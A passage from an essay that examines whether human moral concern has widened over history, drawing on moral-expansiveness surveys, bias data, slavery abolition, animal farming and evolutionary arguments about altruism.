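| Marginalized people | refugee, LGBT+ person, mentally disabled person | 1.79 |
| Out-group | foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 1.54 |
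| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, national park | 1.36 |
| More sentient animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals | fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

Victorians of Sidgwick's time would have recognized the top half of this list. The bottom half would trouble Singer, who bases moral concern on the capacity to suffer. Forests rank slightly above cows, and bees rank far above murderers, even though murderers can suffer.

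The order is similar elsewhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People*, a set of four Chinese studies, found family and close friends at the core, foreigners and gay people at the fringes, and murderers outside. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) gave the full scale to 6,665 people at universities in dozens of countries. The average score was 45.9 out of 90, and differences between countries accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. But the order varies between people. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) combined student samples with nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature.

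A total score combines how many entities a person cares about with how much she cares about each. Suppose one person puts all 15 of the non-villainous humans in the inner circle and everything else outside, scoring 15 × 3 = 45. Another puts the same 15 humans in the outer circle and everything else on the fringes, scoring 15 × 2 + 15 × 1 = 45. The second person includes twice as many entities but gives none of them her full concern. Younger and older children differ in a similar way. Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, had 151 children aged 4 to 10 sort pictures into three zones. Older children cared at least a little about more things, but younger ones more often cared a lot, and the overall level of concern did not change with age.

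A single survey cannot show whether moral circles have grown, and no Victorian scores on this scale exist for comparison. If each generation had a wider circle than the last, young adults should score higher than older ones. But Crimston and colleagues found no relation between age and the full scale, and *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries*, a preprint with 51,404 participants, links wider circles to older age. These results could mean that circles have stopped widening, or that they widen as people age, which would hide the difference between generations. Individual scores are also unstable. When Crimston and colleagues repeated the short version after five weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.61.

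People's answers are somewhat related to how they behave. In the 69-country data, people with wider moral circles kept less money for themselves in an allocation task and gave more to national and international charities. Among the children in Neldner's study, those who cared more about humans gave away more stickers, but the correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in giving.

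### Slavery, women and foreigners

The best evidence for earlier centuries is law. Britain's Parliament banned the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of the empire with an 1833 act. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania, the last country to do so by law, in 1981. Anthis and Paez cite historical work finding that the British trade was highly profitable in the years before the ban. Parliament gave up that profitable trade, so the ban is evidence about choices as well as professed beliefs.

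But the Atlantic slave trade was a contraction of moral concern. Slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe during the Middle Ages, and Europeans then shipped some 12 million Africans across the ocean over about four centuries. Abolition partly undid a wrong that had been growing until shortly before. A graph of moral concern starting in 1750 would therefore show a steep rise but miss the fall that came after 1400.

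Women were never outside the circle of moral concern as foreign slaves were, but they counted for less in law. English wives gained control of their own property in 1882, New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. These changes mostly made women count for more within the circle, and they are among the largest gains in the record because they concern half of humanity.

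Foreigners have gained legal standing too, though not equal consideration. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, recognizes the same basic rights for everyone regardless of national origin, and the Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids states from returning refugees to places where they would face persecution. Governments often break these promises. Even when they keep them, they do far more for their citizens than for foreigners, starting with letting citizens live in the country.

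Writers on moral progress also point to the decline in violence. Kirkland and colleagues repeat the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the rate of violent death in Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. This decline is weaker evidence of wider moral concern than it seems, because people may kill less where the police are likely to catch them, even if they care no more about strangers.

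### Attitudes to minorities

Attitudes are easier to track, at least since 2007. On the website Project Implicit, volunteers report which of two groups they prefer, such as thin people or fat people, which measures explicit bias. They also sort faces and words at speed, and the site estimates implicit bias from how much faster they pair one group with good words than the other. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million American tests from 2007 to 2020. Explicit bias fell on every topic, by 22 percent for age and 98 percent for race. Implicit bias about sexuality, race and skin tone also fell.

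The trend extended beyond the United States. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025) covers 1.4 million participants in 33 other countries between 2009 and 2019. Explicit bias fell on all five topics, by between 18 percent for body weight and 43 percent for sexuality. Implicit bias fell by 36 percent for sexuality, did not change for age, race and body weight, and rose by about 20 percent for skin tone. People's feelings may have changed more slowly than their sense of what is acceptable to say.

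The American trend then reversed. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper by Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that bias had risen on all seven topics. For sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, explicit bias rose by 10 to 108 percent and implicit bias by 6 to 13 percent. Bias rose more among younger respondents, who had previously shown the largest declines. Forecasts from the earlier data had predicted that bias would keep falling.

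These percentage increases start from low levels. Implicit anti-gay bias had fallen by 64 percent, so an index of 100 in 2007 would have stood at 36 in 2020, and a 13 percent rise would bring it back only to about 41. An index that had fallen by 98 percent would stand at 2, and more than doubling would bring it to about 4. So the reversal has undone only a small part of the earlier change. A writer in UnHerd accuses the researchers of overselling the reversal, but other polls also show acceptance falling. According to AlterNet's *Anti-gay bias surging 'sharply' among least expected groups*, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans thought homosexuality morally acceptable in 2022 and 64 percent in 2023. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) notes that Gallup's figure had risen throughout Donald Trump's first term, so the decline began at different times in the two series.

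All the Project Implicit data come from people who chose to visit a website. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the data so that every month has the same mix of age, race, politics and education, but this cannot correct for whatever made people curious about their own prejudice. The questions also measure liking, which differs from moral standing. Someone can prefer the company of young people and still believe that old people's pain matters just as much.

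In the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, acceptance of homosexuality and divorce has risen in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but has changed little on average in Asia and Africa. Countries now differ more on these questions than they did forty years ago.

### Animals

Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Some people campaigned both against slavery and for animals, including William Wilberforce, the leading abolitionist in Parliament, who helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012.

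People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. Anthis and Paez put the number of animals on factory farms at over 100 billion, mostly chickens and fish, and say that about 99 percent of farmed animals in the United States live on such farms. About 87 percent of American adults agree that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, but the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 percent since 1999. Anthis and Paez conclude that the circle of moral concern people report seems to be expanding in some societies, but the circle shown by their choices has clearly narrowed if it includes farmed animals.

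*The moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the reply that factory farming probably did not contract the circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. This is partly right, since a farmer who cares nothing for hens and buys a thousand more neglects more hens, but his concern for each one hasn't changed. Still, farmed animals were not entirely outside the circle. The British Parliament had protected cattle since 1822, and a hen that cannot move about freely gets less consideration than a hen in a farmyard, whatever her owner says about her. So animals have more legal protection and people profess more concern for them, but people treat most farmed animals worse than before.

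### The narrowing circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that moral concern appears to have widened because people leave out the cases where it narrowed. When modern people come to care about more beings, they call it progress, and when they come to care about fewer, they say that the excluded beings don't exist or never mattered. The gods have lost more of this concern than any other beings. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan and passed on Pan's complaint that Athens was neglecting him. The legislature listened respectfully and made amends. Greeks also consulted oracles on matters of state, and their gods owned land, slaves and treasure.

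The dead have lost much of the moral concern they once received. Greek and Roman households held land partly in trust for buried ancestors and unborn descendants, and the dead relied on the living to perform their rites. Europeans later dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into brown paint. People today sell the family estate for a good price, and few can name their great-grandparents. Courts refuse to enforce many conditions that the dead tried to impose forever.

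C. S. Lewis, whom Branwen quotes, said that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which was an advance in knowledge and not in morals. Similarly, a man is no more humane for setting no mousetraps if he believes there are no mice in the house. By the same reasoning, people who stop sacrificing to Pan because they no longer believe in him have not narrowed their moral concern.

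But this answer also weakens the case for an expanding circle. In the early 1980s, scientists widely dismissed the zoologist Donald Griffin for discussing animal awareness, and in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not alone in having the brain structures that generate consciousness. If people come to protect animals because they have learned that animals feel, their factual beliefs have changed, and by Lewis's standard their morals have not. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral…* (2026), a study of 1,255 people in six countries, reports that in every country an entity's moral standing was most strongly related to how sentient participants thought it was. Factual discoveries should be treated the same way whether they support the expanding circle or count against it.

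Changes in factual belief also can't explain all the losses of moral concern. Branwen observes that atheists are a small minority in almost every country, yet believers let builders and businesses do what they like with sacred places. Disbelief can't explain the loss of concern for ancestors either, since nobody doubts that their ancestors existed.

Singer would answer that the dead feel nothing, so a neglected grave harms no one. Many people will agree, but Branwen objects that counting only sentient beings excludes many of the largest losses by definition. A defender of the trend can still claim more narrowly that concern has widened among beings whom both earlier and later people took to exist and to be capable of suffering. This claim is reasonable and arguably the important one, but it can't be evidence that history has been moving towards sentience as the test for moral concern.

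Some cases complicate the claim that moral concern has widened. Infants have gained protection. Rome's early law code, the Twelve Tables, ordered fathers to kill deformed newborns, and historians dispute whether Athenians abandoned as many as a fifth of their baby girls or far fewer. Foetuses have gained and lost protection several times, and whether looser abortion laws narrow the circle of moral concern depends on whether a foetus belonged in it. Judicial torture was rare in parts of northern Europe before Roman rule, common under it, and rare again afterwards, then returned when rising states revived Roman law. Prisoners are no longer put on the rack, but Branwen cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men are in solitary confinement on any given day, and a Justice Department figure of 216,000 people sexually abused in detention in 2008.

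### Groups that lost their place

Moral concern has sometimes clearly narrowed. German Jews gained equal rights throughout the new empire in 1871. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship, and within ten years the German state and its collaborators had murdered about six million of Europe's Jews. The same government had passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, so it extended legal protection to animals while removing it from Jews. Democracies have also taken rights from minorities, though less severely. In 1942 the United States began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

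Anthis and Paez think groups that have made significant gains, such as women, people of colour and children, are not very likely to lose them. They may be right about the long run. But German Jews had been legal equals for over sixty years when the Nazis took power, and many thought their position was secure. The recent rise in American bias is tiny by comparison, though it also surprised the people who had forecast the trend.

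### Which version of the trend holds up

The record supports a smaller claim than Lecky's. Since the late eighteenth century, laws and professed attitudes in much of the world have moved many humans closer to the standing that favoured groups already had. This is gross expansion, and among humans it is probably net expansion too, because women and formerly enslaved peoples have gained so much. The evidence does not show a steady widening across all of history. The evidence that concern for animals has widened is much stronger for what people say than for what they do. There is no neutral way to decide whether the circle has grown overall, because the answer depends on whether gods, foetuses and the dead belong in the count, and on whether a hundred billion farmed animals count as individuals or as a few species.

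The timing is also a problem for the expanding-circle argument. People have reasoned carefully about ethics since at least the time of Socrates, but they kept buying and selling slaves for most of the next two thousand years.

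## Was reasoning the cause of the widening?

Anyone who credits the widening to reasoning has to explain why it took so long. Singer expected progress to be uneven, as in biological evolution, where nothing may happen for many generations until a better-adapted mutation appears and spreads. People can likewise accept customary limits for centuries until somebody questions them. This account fits the delay, but it would fit almost any delay. Singer has two stronger reasons for thinking that reasoning was a cause. Moral teachers in separate traditions arrived at much the same impartial principle, and natural selection should have eliminated kindness to strangers if it rested on feeling alone.

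### The Golden Rule in separate traditions

Jewish law required people to love their neighbours as themselves. Jesus made this one of his two great commandments and told his followers to treat others as they would like to be treated. At about the same time, Rabbi Hillel said that the whole Torah came down to not doing to your neighbour what is hateful to you. When somebody asked Confucius for a single word to live by, he suggested "reciprocity" and explained it in nearly the same terms. The Indian epic the *Mahabharata* calls a similar rule "the sum of righteousness".

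Singer thinks this repetition would be puzzling if ethics were only a product of evolved tendencies to help kin, partners and perhaps a small group. A reciprocal altruist treats others as they have treated her, whereas the Golden Rule requires her to treat them as she wants them to treat her, whether or not they are likely to reciprocate. Singer concludes that reasoning took these teachers beyond the evolved forms of altruism.

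The traditions are less separate than his list suggests, since Jesus and Hillel knew the same scriptures. The rule also doesn't specify who counts as others. The command to love one's neighbour comes from Leviticus, which also lets Israelites enslave foreigners. So people can follow the rule strictly among themselves without applying it to outsiders. The Stoics are better evidence. Seneca valued the community of all rational beings above any community a person enters by accident of birth, though he was rich and owned slaves.

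Something other than reasoning might also lead separate societies to agree. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post written as a dialogue, discusses the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the worldwide drift towards liberal values as evidence that people are discovering moral truths. One speaker points out that clothing has also become simpler everywhere, and not because simple clothing is objectively correct. Once the middle classes could afford ornate clothes, wearing them no longer showed that someone was rich. The other speaker replies that moral change may likewise be a side effect of growing wealth, an idea the speaker credits to the economist Robin Hanson.

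The teachers on Singer's list all reasoned, but they also all lived in large societies with towns and markets, where people often dealt with strangers and needed rules for doing so. The Golden Rule would have been useful there even if nobody had derived it from a principle. Singer's theory would lead us to expect the rule to appear independently, but so would a theory based on the growth of communities.

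### Could selection keep reasoning and drop the kindness?

Singer's second argument extends biologists' puzzle about altruism to the case of strangers. Early humans with a broad, unselfish benevolence should have left fewer descendants than their neighbours, so he infers that feeling alone can't explain why kindness to strangers persists. Reasoning might explain it, because selection strongly favours the ability to reason. If that ability brings with it an appreciation of why strangers matter, selection would keep both, since the benefits of reasoning outweigh the disadvantage of occasionally helping strangers.

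Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who reason badly raise 2 children on average, that reasoning well adds 1, and that helping strangers lowers the number by 0.2. Good reasoners who help strangers then raise 2.8 and replace the bad reasoners, but good reasoners who ignore strangers raise 3 and replace everybody. The usefulness of reasoning therefore protects kindness to strangers only if good reasoners who ignore strangers can't arise. Singer sees the problem, and writes that "if the link could easily be severed, evolutionary pressure would sever it". He replies that being able to reason and being able to see the reasons for wider concern are essentially the same ability, just as anyone who can reason adequately can follow Euclid.

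Even if he is right about this, selection only needs to stop people from acting on these reasons, not from seeing them. Singer grants that many people rarely or never act from the impartial standpoint, and that some swindlers reason brilliantly. He thinks discomfort with inconsistency moves people to act on their reasoning. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance and compared it to hunger. But people can relieve it without changing their conduct, which is usually easier than helping strangers. As Singer also notes, they can adopt an implausible belief that reconciles their principles with their behavior, or they can lose interest in the subject.

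In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber describe how Thomas Jefferson's intelligence helped him keep both his slaves and his Enlightenment ideals, despite the conflict between them. He had inherited the slaves and adopted the ideals later. He wrote that all men are created equal while he owned nearly two hundred people. In his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he argued that emancipation would end in a war of extermination between the races, and he claimed that black people's griefs were brief and that they seemed to need less sleep.

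The same chapter describes an experiment from the 1970s by Melvin Snyder and colleagues. Students chose between two old comedies playing on separate screens in one room. Someone wearing heavy metal braces sat in front of one screen, and someone with no visible disability sat in front of the other. The students consistently preferred whichever film let them avoid the person with the braces. When both screens showed the same film, so that they had no excuse, they were much less likely to avoid that person.

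Mercier and Sperber think that people evolved to reason in order to justify themselves to others and to judge the justifications others give. People are biased and lazy when they justify what they already want, but more discerning about other people's reasons. If so, selection has partly broken Singer's link, because someone who reasons alone about her own conduct can usually find an excuse. But selection could not easily make people indifferent to good arguments, because they would then be unable to tell good advice from bad. On this view, reasoning should widen concern mainly when people argue with one another, and work best on those who lose little by agreeing.

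### Kindness that needs no argument

Singer also assumes that selection would have removed a kindness based on feeling, but there may not have been enough time for that. Britain's blood transfusion service was about thirty years old when he wrote, and even the Golden Rule has existed for only about a hundred generations. Kindness to strangers may also have benefited those who felt it.

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip waiters they will never see again. Many people also share in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger they meet only once. *Why humans might help strangers* adds everyday cases, such as helping a struggling parent carry a pram down stairs.

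In 2011 the psychologist Andrew Delton and colleagues published a computer model of how such generosity could evolve. Simulated agents met in pairs, some once and others many times, and had only unreliable clues about which kind of meeting it was. Over many generations, selection favoured agents who cooperated even when the clues suggested they would never meet the other again, because wasting one act of help did less harm than losing every later exchange with a possible partner.

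Say that one act of help costs 1 unit, and that a lasting partnership would be worth 20 units after all costs. If p is the chance that the stranger will come back and return the help, helping is worthwhile on average when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which holds whenever p is more than 1/21, or about 5 percent. A person who is 94 percent sure that she'll never see the stranger again should still help. In a small band she would often turn out to have gained by it. In a large city, where most strangers really are gone for good, the same disposition misfires and she helps people who can never repay her.

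This explanation predicts that people will be kind to strangers who have offered no argument for it, particularly when those strangers seem like possible partners because they have a face or a name. Results from the dictator game support the first part of this prediction. The explanation undermines Singer's claim that kindness without reasoning would be mysterious, but it accounts only for modest help, not for people giving up a profitable trade for the sake of strangers overseas.

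Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, tested whether more demanding kindness could survive. They had language models control the members of a simulated prehistoric band, who gather plants, hunt, talk, share food, fight and have children. Each agent has one of four moral types taken from Singer's circles. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents also care about relatives, reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. Each run begins with two agents of each type, and children inherit their parents' type unchanged. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had a living member at step 80.

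| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less chance to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that broader moral circles generally produce better evolutionary outcomes. Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived 12 times, reciprocal agents 10, kin-focused agents 8 and selfish agents 4. But when food was plentiful, kin-focused agents did best, because they accepted help from universal agents and used the surplus for their own children. Many of the differences come down to a single run. Selfish agents were also at a disadvantage because the researchers defined them as having children without caring for them, and newborns have little health and usually need food from their parents.

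The simulation can't show that reasoning widens concern, because the researchers' instructions fix each agent's type from the start and no agent's circle ever changes. It suggests, however, that unconditional help can survive among a few individuals who keep meeting. Universal agents did best when nobody could see anybody else's type, since they wasted no time judging others and rejected no allies by mistake. Within a group, this result challenges Singer's assumption that selection would eliminate boundless benevolence unless reasoning kept it alive. It isn't evidence about concern beyond the group, because the simulated band has no neighbours and its "universal" agents never meet an outsider.

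### Did people become better reasoners?

The evolved dispositions of the British were about the same in 1500 as in 1800, so they can't explain why Britain abandoned the slave trade when it did. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that moral improvements came from "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking" as well as from a few outstanding thinkers. He borrowed Singer's image and called improved reasoning an "escalator of reason", one of several forces that he thinks reduced violence. His evidence includes the Flynn effect, the steady rise in intelligence test scores in many countries during the twentieth century.

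*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), an article in *Philosophical Explorations*, objects that intelligence may have little to do with how often people reason about morality, or with how readily this reasoning changes their minds. The rise in intelligence scores in the twentieth century also came too late to explain early cases such as the abolition of the slave trade, though it might help explain the later decline of racism.

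The article's main target is a more careful theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell (2022). They think people first learn facts about another group, for example that women can do high-status jobs or that racism does great harm. People then notice that they treat similar cases differently for no good reason, and revise the less defensible judgment.

To show that reasoning caused the widening, we need evidence that the same people became both more knowledgeable and more tolerant, and that they learned the facts first. A rise in both knowledge and tolerance across a population doesn't establish this. Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 40 learn how slaves live and 40 turn against slavery. If the two changes were unrelated, we would still expect about 16 people (40 percent of 40) to be in both groups, and there might be none. People who have already become more tolerant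 may also seek out other groups and learn about them afterwards. Growing wealth could cause both changes by leaving people with fewer worries and more time to read. And learning that someone is suffering can arouse sympathy or guilt in people even if they haven't compared cases.

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* concludes that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. That conclusion is about reasoning as a direct cause, where many individuals reason their way to a new belief. Reasoning could also work indirectly, if a few people changed their minds by thinking and everyone else followed because of law, fashion or respect for those people. This route is much easier to believe, and Singer has an example that fits it. When a German who owned property in France died, the French state used to confiscate it. The revolutionary assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary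 to human brotherhood, which required only a majority of legislators. Within a few years, Napoleon's legal code limited the right to foreigners whose countries gave the French the same right, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer credits the outcome to reasoning, but a country that wants foreign investment also has a commercial motive for letting foreigners' heirs inherit.

### Growing communities, markets and religions

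The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck also noticed that the moral circle tends to expand, but he attributed this to the growth of altruistic feelings, which he took to be the basis of all morality. He argued that people's sympathies grew as their communities grew from the village to the nation and then towards the whole world. Singer accepts this as part of the explanation. Groups that hunt together or exchange goods gain from reciprocal altruism, so gratitude and fairness can spread beyond the group.

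If this were the whole explanation, concern should follow contact and reach those who can give something back. Napoleon's rule on inheritance fits that prediction well, but concern for animals does not, and neither does concern for Africans in the eighteenth century. Europeans had more dealings with Africa than ever before, and these consisted largely of buying people.

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, offer the best evidence that trade matters. They propose that, because kinship and reciprocity do not readily extend to large groups of unrelated people, large societies spread when their norms and institutions supported successful dealings with strangers. They ran three behavioural experiments in 15 populations and measured how much of their food people bought rather than produced. Populations that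 bought more of their calories divided money more fairly, and larger communities were more willing to punish unfairness. Richard McElreath, one of the researchers, explained that everyone in a small Kansas town knows everyone else, so the town can rely on reputation, whereas New Yorkers need something else, such as punishment. Knowledge Problem's *God and Mammon Both Teach Fairness* (2010) reports that people who belonged to a world religion also tended to behave more fairly.

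These results show that norms of fairness vary with people's way of life, so fairness to an unknown partner isn't just a fixed instinct. But the partners belonged to the same community, so the experiments don't measure concern for foreigners. People who already deal fairly with strangers may also find it easier to trade, which would reverse cause and effect.

Growing communities may also have helped by exposing people to argument. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described how discussion put pressure on white Americans' racism. When people argue about morals, somebody usually appeals to principles about all human beings, because every group shares them. People who move around and talk more therefore find it harder to ignore conflicts between their general principles and their local prejudices. On Myrdal's account, contact and reasoning are parts of one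 process. In his 2011 preface, Singer wondered how the internet would affect this process and called it an experiment already under way. Americans' recorded bias fell for years after that and then rose between 2021 and 2024, so the early results are mixed.

### Safety and wealth

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose that human morality adjusts to its environment, much as some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they develop in water that contains chemical traces of predators. For much of human prehistory, strangers could bring disease, violence or competition for food, so excluding them was an advantage when such threats were present. In safer conditions, the same psychology can produce a more inclusive morality. This is their answer to evoconservatives, who think human nature sets a narrow limit on moral concern.

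The primatologist Frans de Waal also thought that concern depends on security, but he emphasized priorities more than threats. He pictured the moral circles as a pyramid floating in water, with the self at the top, then family, then the wider community and finally other species. The more resources people have, the more of the pyramid rises above the water. He thought people could care about the outer circles only when the inner ones were safe, and that they would look after their own first when supplies ran short.

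Both accounts predict that concern will widen in safe, rich times and narrow in dangerous ones. The cases of narrowing support this fairly well. The Nazis gained power during a severe economic depression, and the United States interned Japanese Americans after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The order of events in Europe also fits. Sauer and colleagues date the start of the decline in violence to about 1450, and Buchanan and Powell credit that decline largely to states getting better at keeping the peace.

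Security explains less well who got rights and who opposed them. The planters of Virginia were among the richest people in America, and they defended slavery. Many early British opponents of the slave trade lived in crowded industrial towns. In British ports, the navy seized thousands of men and forced them to serve for years, with floggings, scurvy and malaria. Safe and wealthy people can also spend their money on themselves. Security may make people more willing to consider a stranger's claim, but someone still has to make the claim. Buchanan and Powell's theory therefore doesn't really compete with Singer's, since they count a change as moral progress only if people's moral powers, including moral reasoning, helped bring it about.

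### The abolition of the British slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best test of these explanations, because the arguments are on record and the economic interests are fairly clear. By the late eighteenth century, the British dominated the Atlantic slave trade and had just acquired new land in the Americas for slaves to work. As Mercier and Sperber point out, this gave Britain an economic reason to want more slaves.

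Supporters of the slave trade gave reasons too. They said that life in Africa was so harsh that most captives were glad to leave, and that the crews amused them with music on the voyage. In his *History of Jamaica*, Edward Long blamed the constant need for new slaves on the promiscuity of enslaved women, which he claimed kept them from having children. Few people in Britain had reliable information to answer these claims. The supporters' best arguments were economic. Liverpool depended on the trade and Manchester's mills on cotton picked by slaves, and some writers claimed that £70 million was at stake.

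The abolitionists pointed out that the British thought of themselves as a free and Christian people but ran the largest slave trade in the world. This argument was too abstract to win alone. Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence about the ships and plantations, and a summary of witnesses' testimony to Parliament became the campaign's main document. In Parliament, Wilberforce turned his opponents' claims against them. When slavers said that no merchant would harm his own cargo, he replied that their profits depended on crowding the captives and giving them little food. Long had written that slaves who did the least and easiest work had the most children, and Wilberforce concluded that owners who treated their slaves less brutally would not need to import any more.

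These arguments, or the popular support they attracted, persuaded Members of Parliament. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. More than ten thousand people in Manchester had already signed a petition against it, although their town depended on cotton. If people's moral opinions only reflected their economic interests, this should not have happened.

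The campaign appealed to feeling at every stage. Poets tried to make readers see the slaves as fully human, and freed slaves published successful autobiographies. The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", which is an argument as well as an appeal to pity. Clarkson's evidence gave readers premises for an argument, but it must also have horrified them. We can't determine from the historical record whether argument or feeling mattered more.

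National pride also helped. The philosopher Agnes Tam (2020) argues that people could accept that the slave trade was cruel and still support it, because they associated it with British freedom and honour. In her view, the abolitionists succeeded by persuading the British that honour required them to end it. If she is right, the arguments that moved people relied partly on their pride in living up to British standards, although the people who benefited were Africans. This differs from Singer's account, in which people discover that their own society has no special importance.

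Politics determined the timing. The House of Lords delayed the 1792 measure, and fear of the French Revolution and of Napoleon then made every radical cause look dangerous for years. This is what Buchanan and Powell would expect. But Britain was still at war with Napoleon when the ban passed in 1807, after the Commons had voted for it by 283 to 16. The navy had removed the immediate threat of invasion at Trafalgar in 1805. A year later, the abolitionists persuaded Parliament to stop British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, a measure they could present as a way to hurt France. It ended a large part of the trade before the main vote.

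Most of the arguments against slavery were not new. The abolitionists added evidence and the means of spreading it, through newspapers and public meetings in fast-growing towns. This helps explain the long delay after Socrates. Philosophers could always reason about slavery, but for most of history they had no way to show detailed evidence of its cruelty to a large public that could pressure lawmakers.

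The argument also influenced some people more than others. Jefferson knew the case against slavery as well as anyone, and he kept his slaves. George Washington freed his own only in his will, and Benjamin Franklin freed his while he was alive. Most of the British who signed petitions owned no slaves and had little to lose by agreeing. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire, it paid nothing to the people who had been enslaved and paid their owners 20 million pounds, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending at the time.

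## Do people care about more others after reasoning about it?

Psychologists can give an argument to some people and not others, then compare how the two groups behave, which is impossible for a historical case like Britain's abolition campaign. Most of these experiments concern eating less meat or giving money to poor people abroad, two causes that Singer has championed.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

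The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the best-known reason to expect such experiments to fail. Around 2000, he and his colleagues told students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, and keeping the secret brings them closer. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story contained none. Many ended up saying they were sure it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and concluded that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

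In Singer's account, people revise their judgments because their neighbours ask for reasons. Haidt's students ran out of reasons for condemning a story about sibling incest, and kept their judgments anyway. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people don't believe the story's claim that the incest was harmless. They think the siblings would probably come to harm. If so, they have a sensible reason for their judgment.

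The quality of the argument also matters. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave some participants a good argument for tolerating Julie and Mark, which was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, and the pair had used contraception. Others read a weak argument, that the act adds to the amount of love in the world. Among participants who had to wait two minutes before answering, those who read the good argument judged the pair more leniently than those who read the weak one. Reflection can therefore make people more tolerant of a prohibited act, but this experiment did not test whether it can make them care about more others.

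### How ethics professors behave

If reasoning about ethics widened people's concern, we would expect ethics professors to show more concern for others than other professors do, since they reason about ethics for a living. But a series of studies by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, summarized in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), found that ethicists behaved no better overall. They were no better about giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers or returning library books. German ethicists in the 1930s were no more likely than other professors to refuse to join the Nazi party.

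Ethicists were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet they reported eating it about as often. Paul Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists condemned eating meat more and also reported eating less of it.

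These studies compare people who became ethicists with people who did not, so they can't show what effect studying ethics has. Ethicists may have already made any changes they were going to make as undergraduates. They may also behave as their colleagues do, regardless of their own conclusions. Still, decades of moral reasoning don't seem to steadily widen the concern people show in their conduct, although a simple reading of Singer's escalator predicts that they would. The finding fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people who reason alone about their own conduct can usually find an excuse for it.

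### Teaching the ethics of meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four usable studies of students' behaviour. These suggested no overall effect, but they were too few to settle the question. He then set up a better test with Singer and the philosopher Bradford Cokelet. Singer and Cokelet expected students who studied the arguments against eating meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

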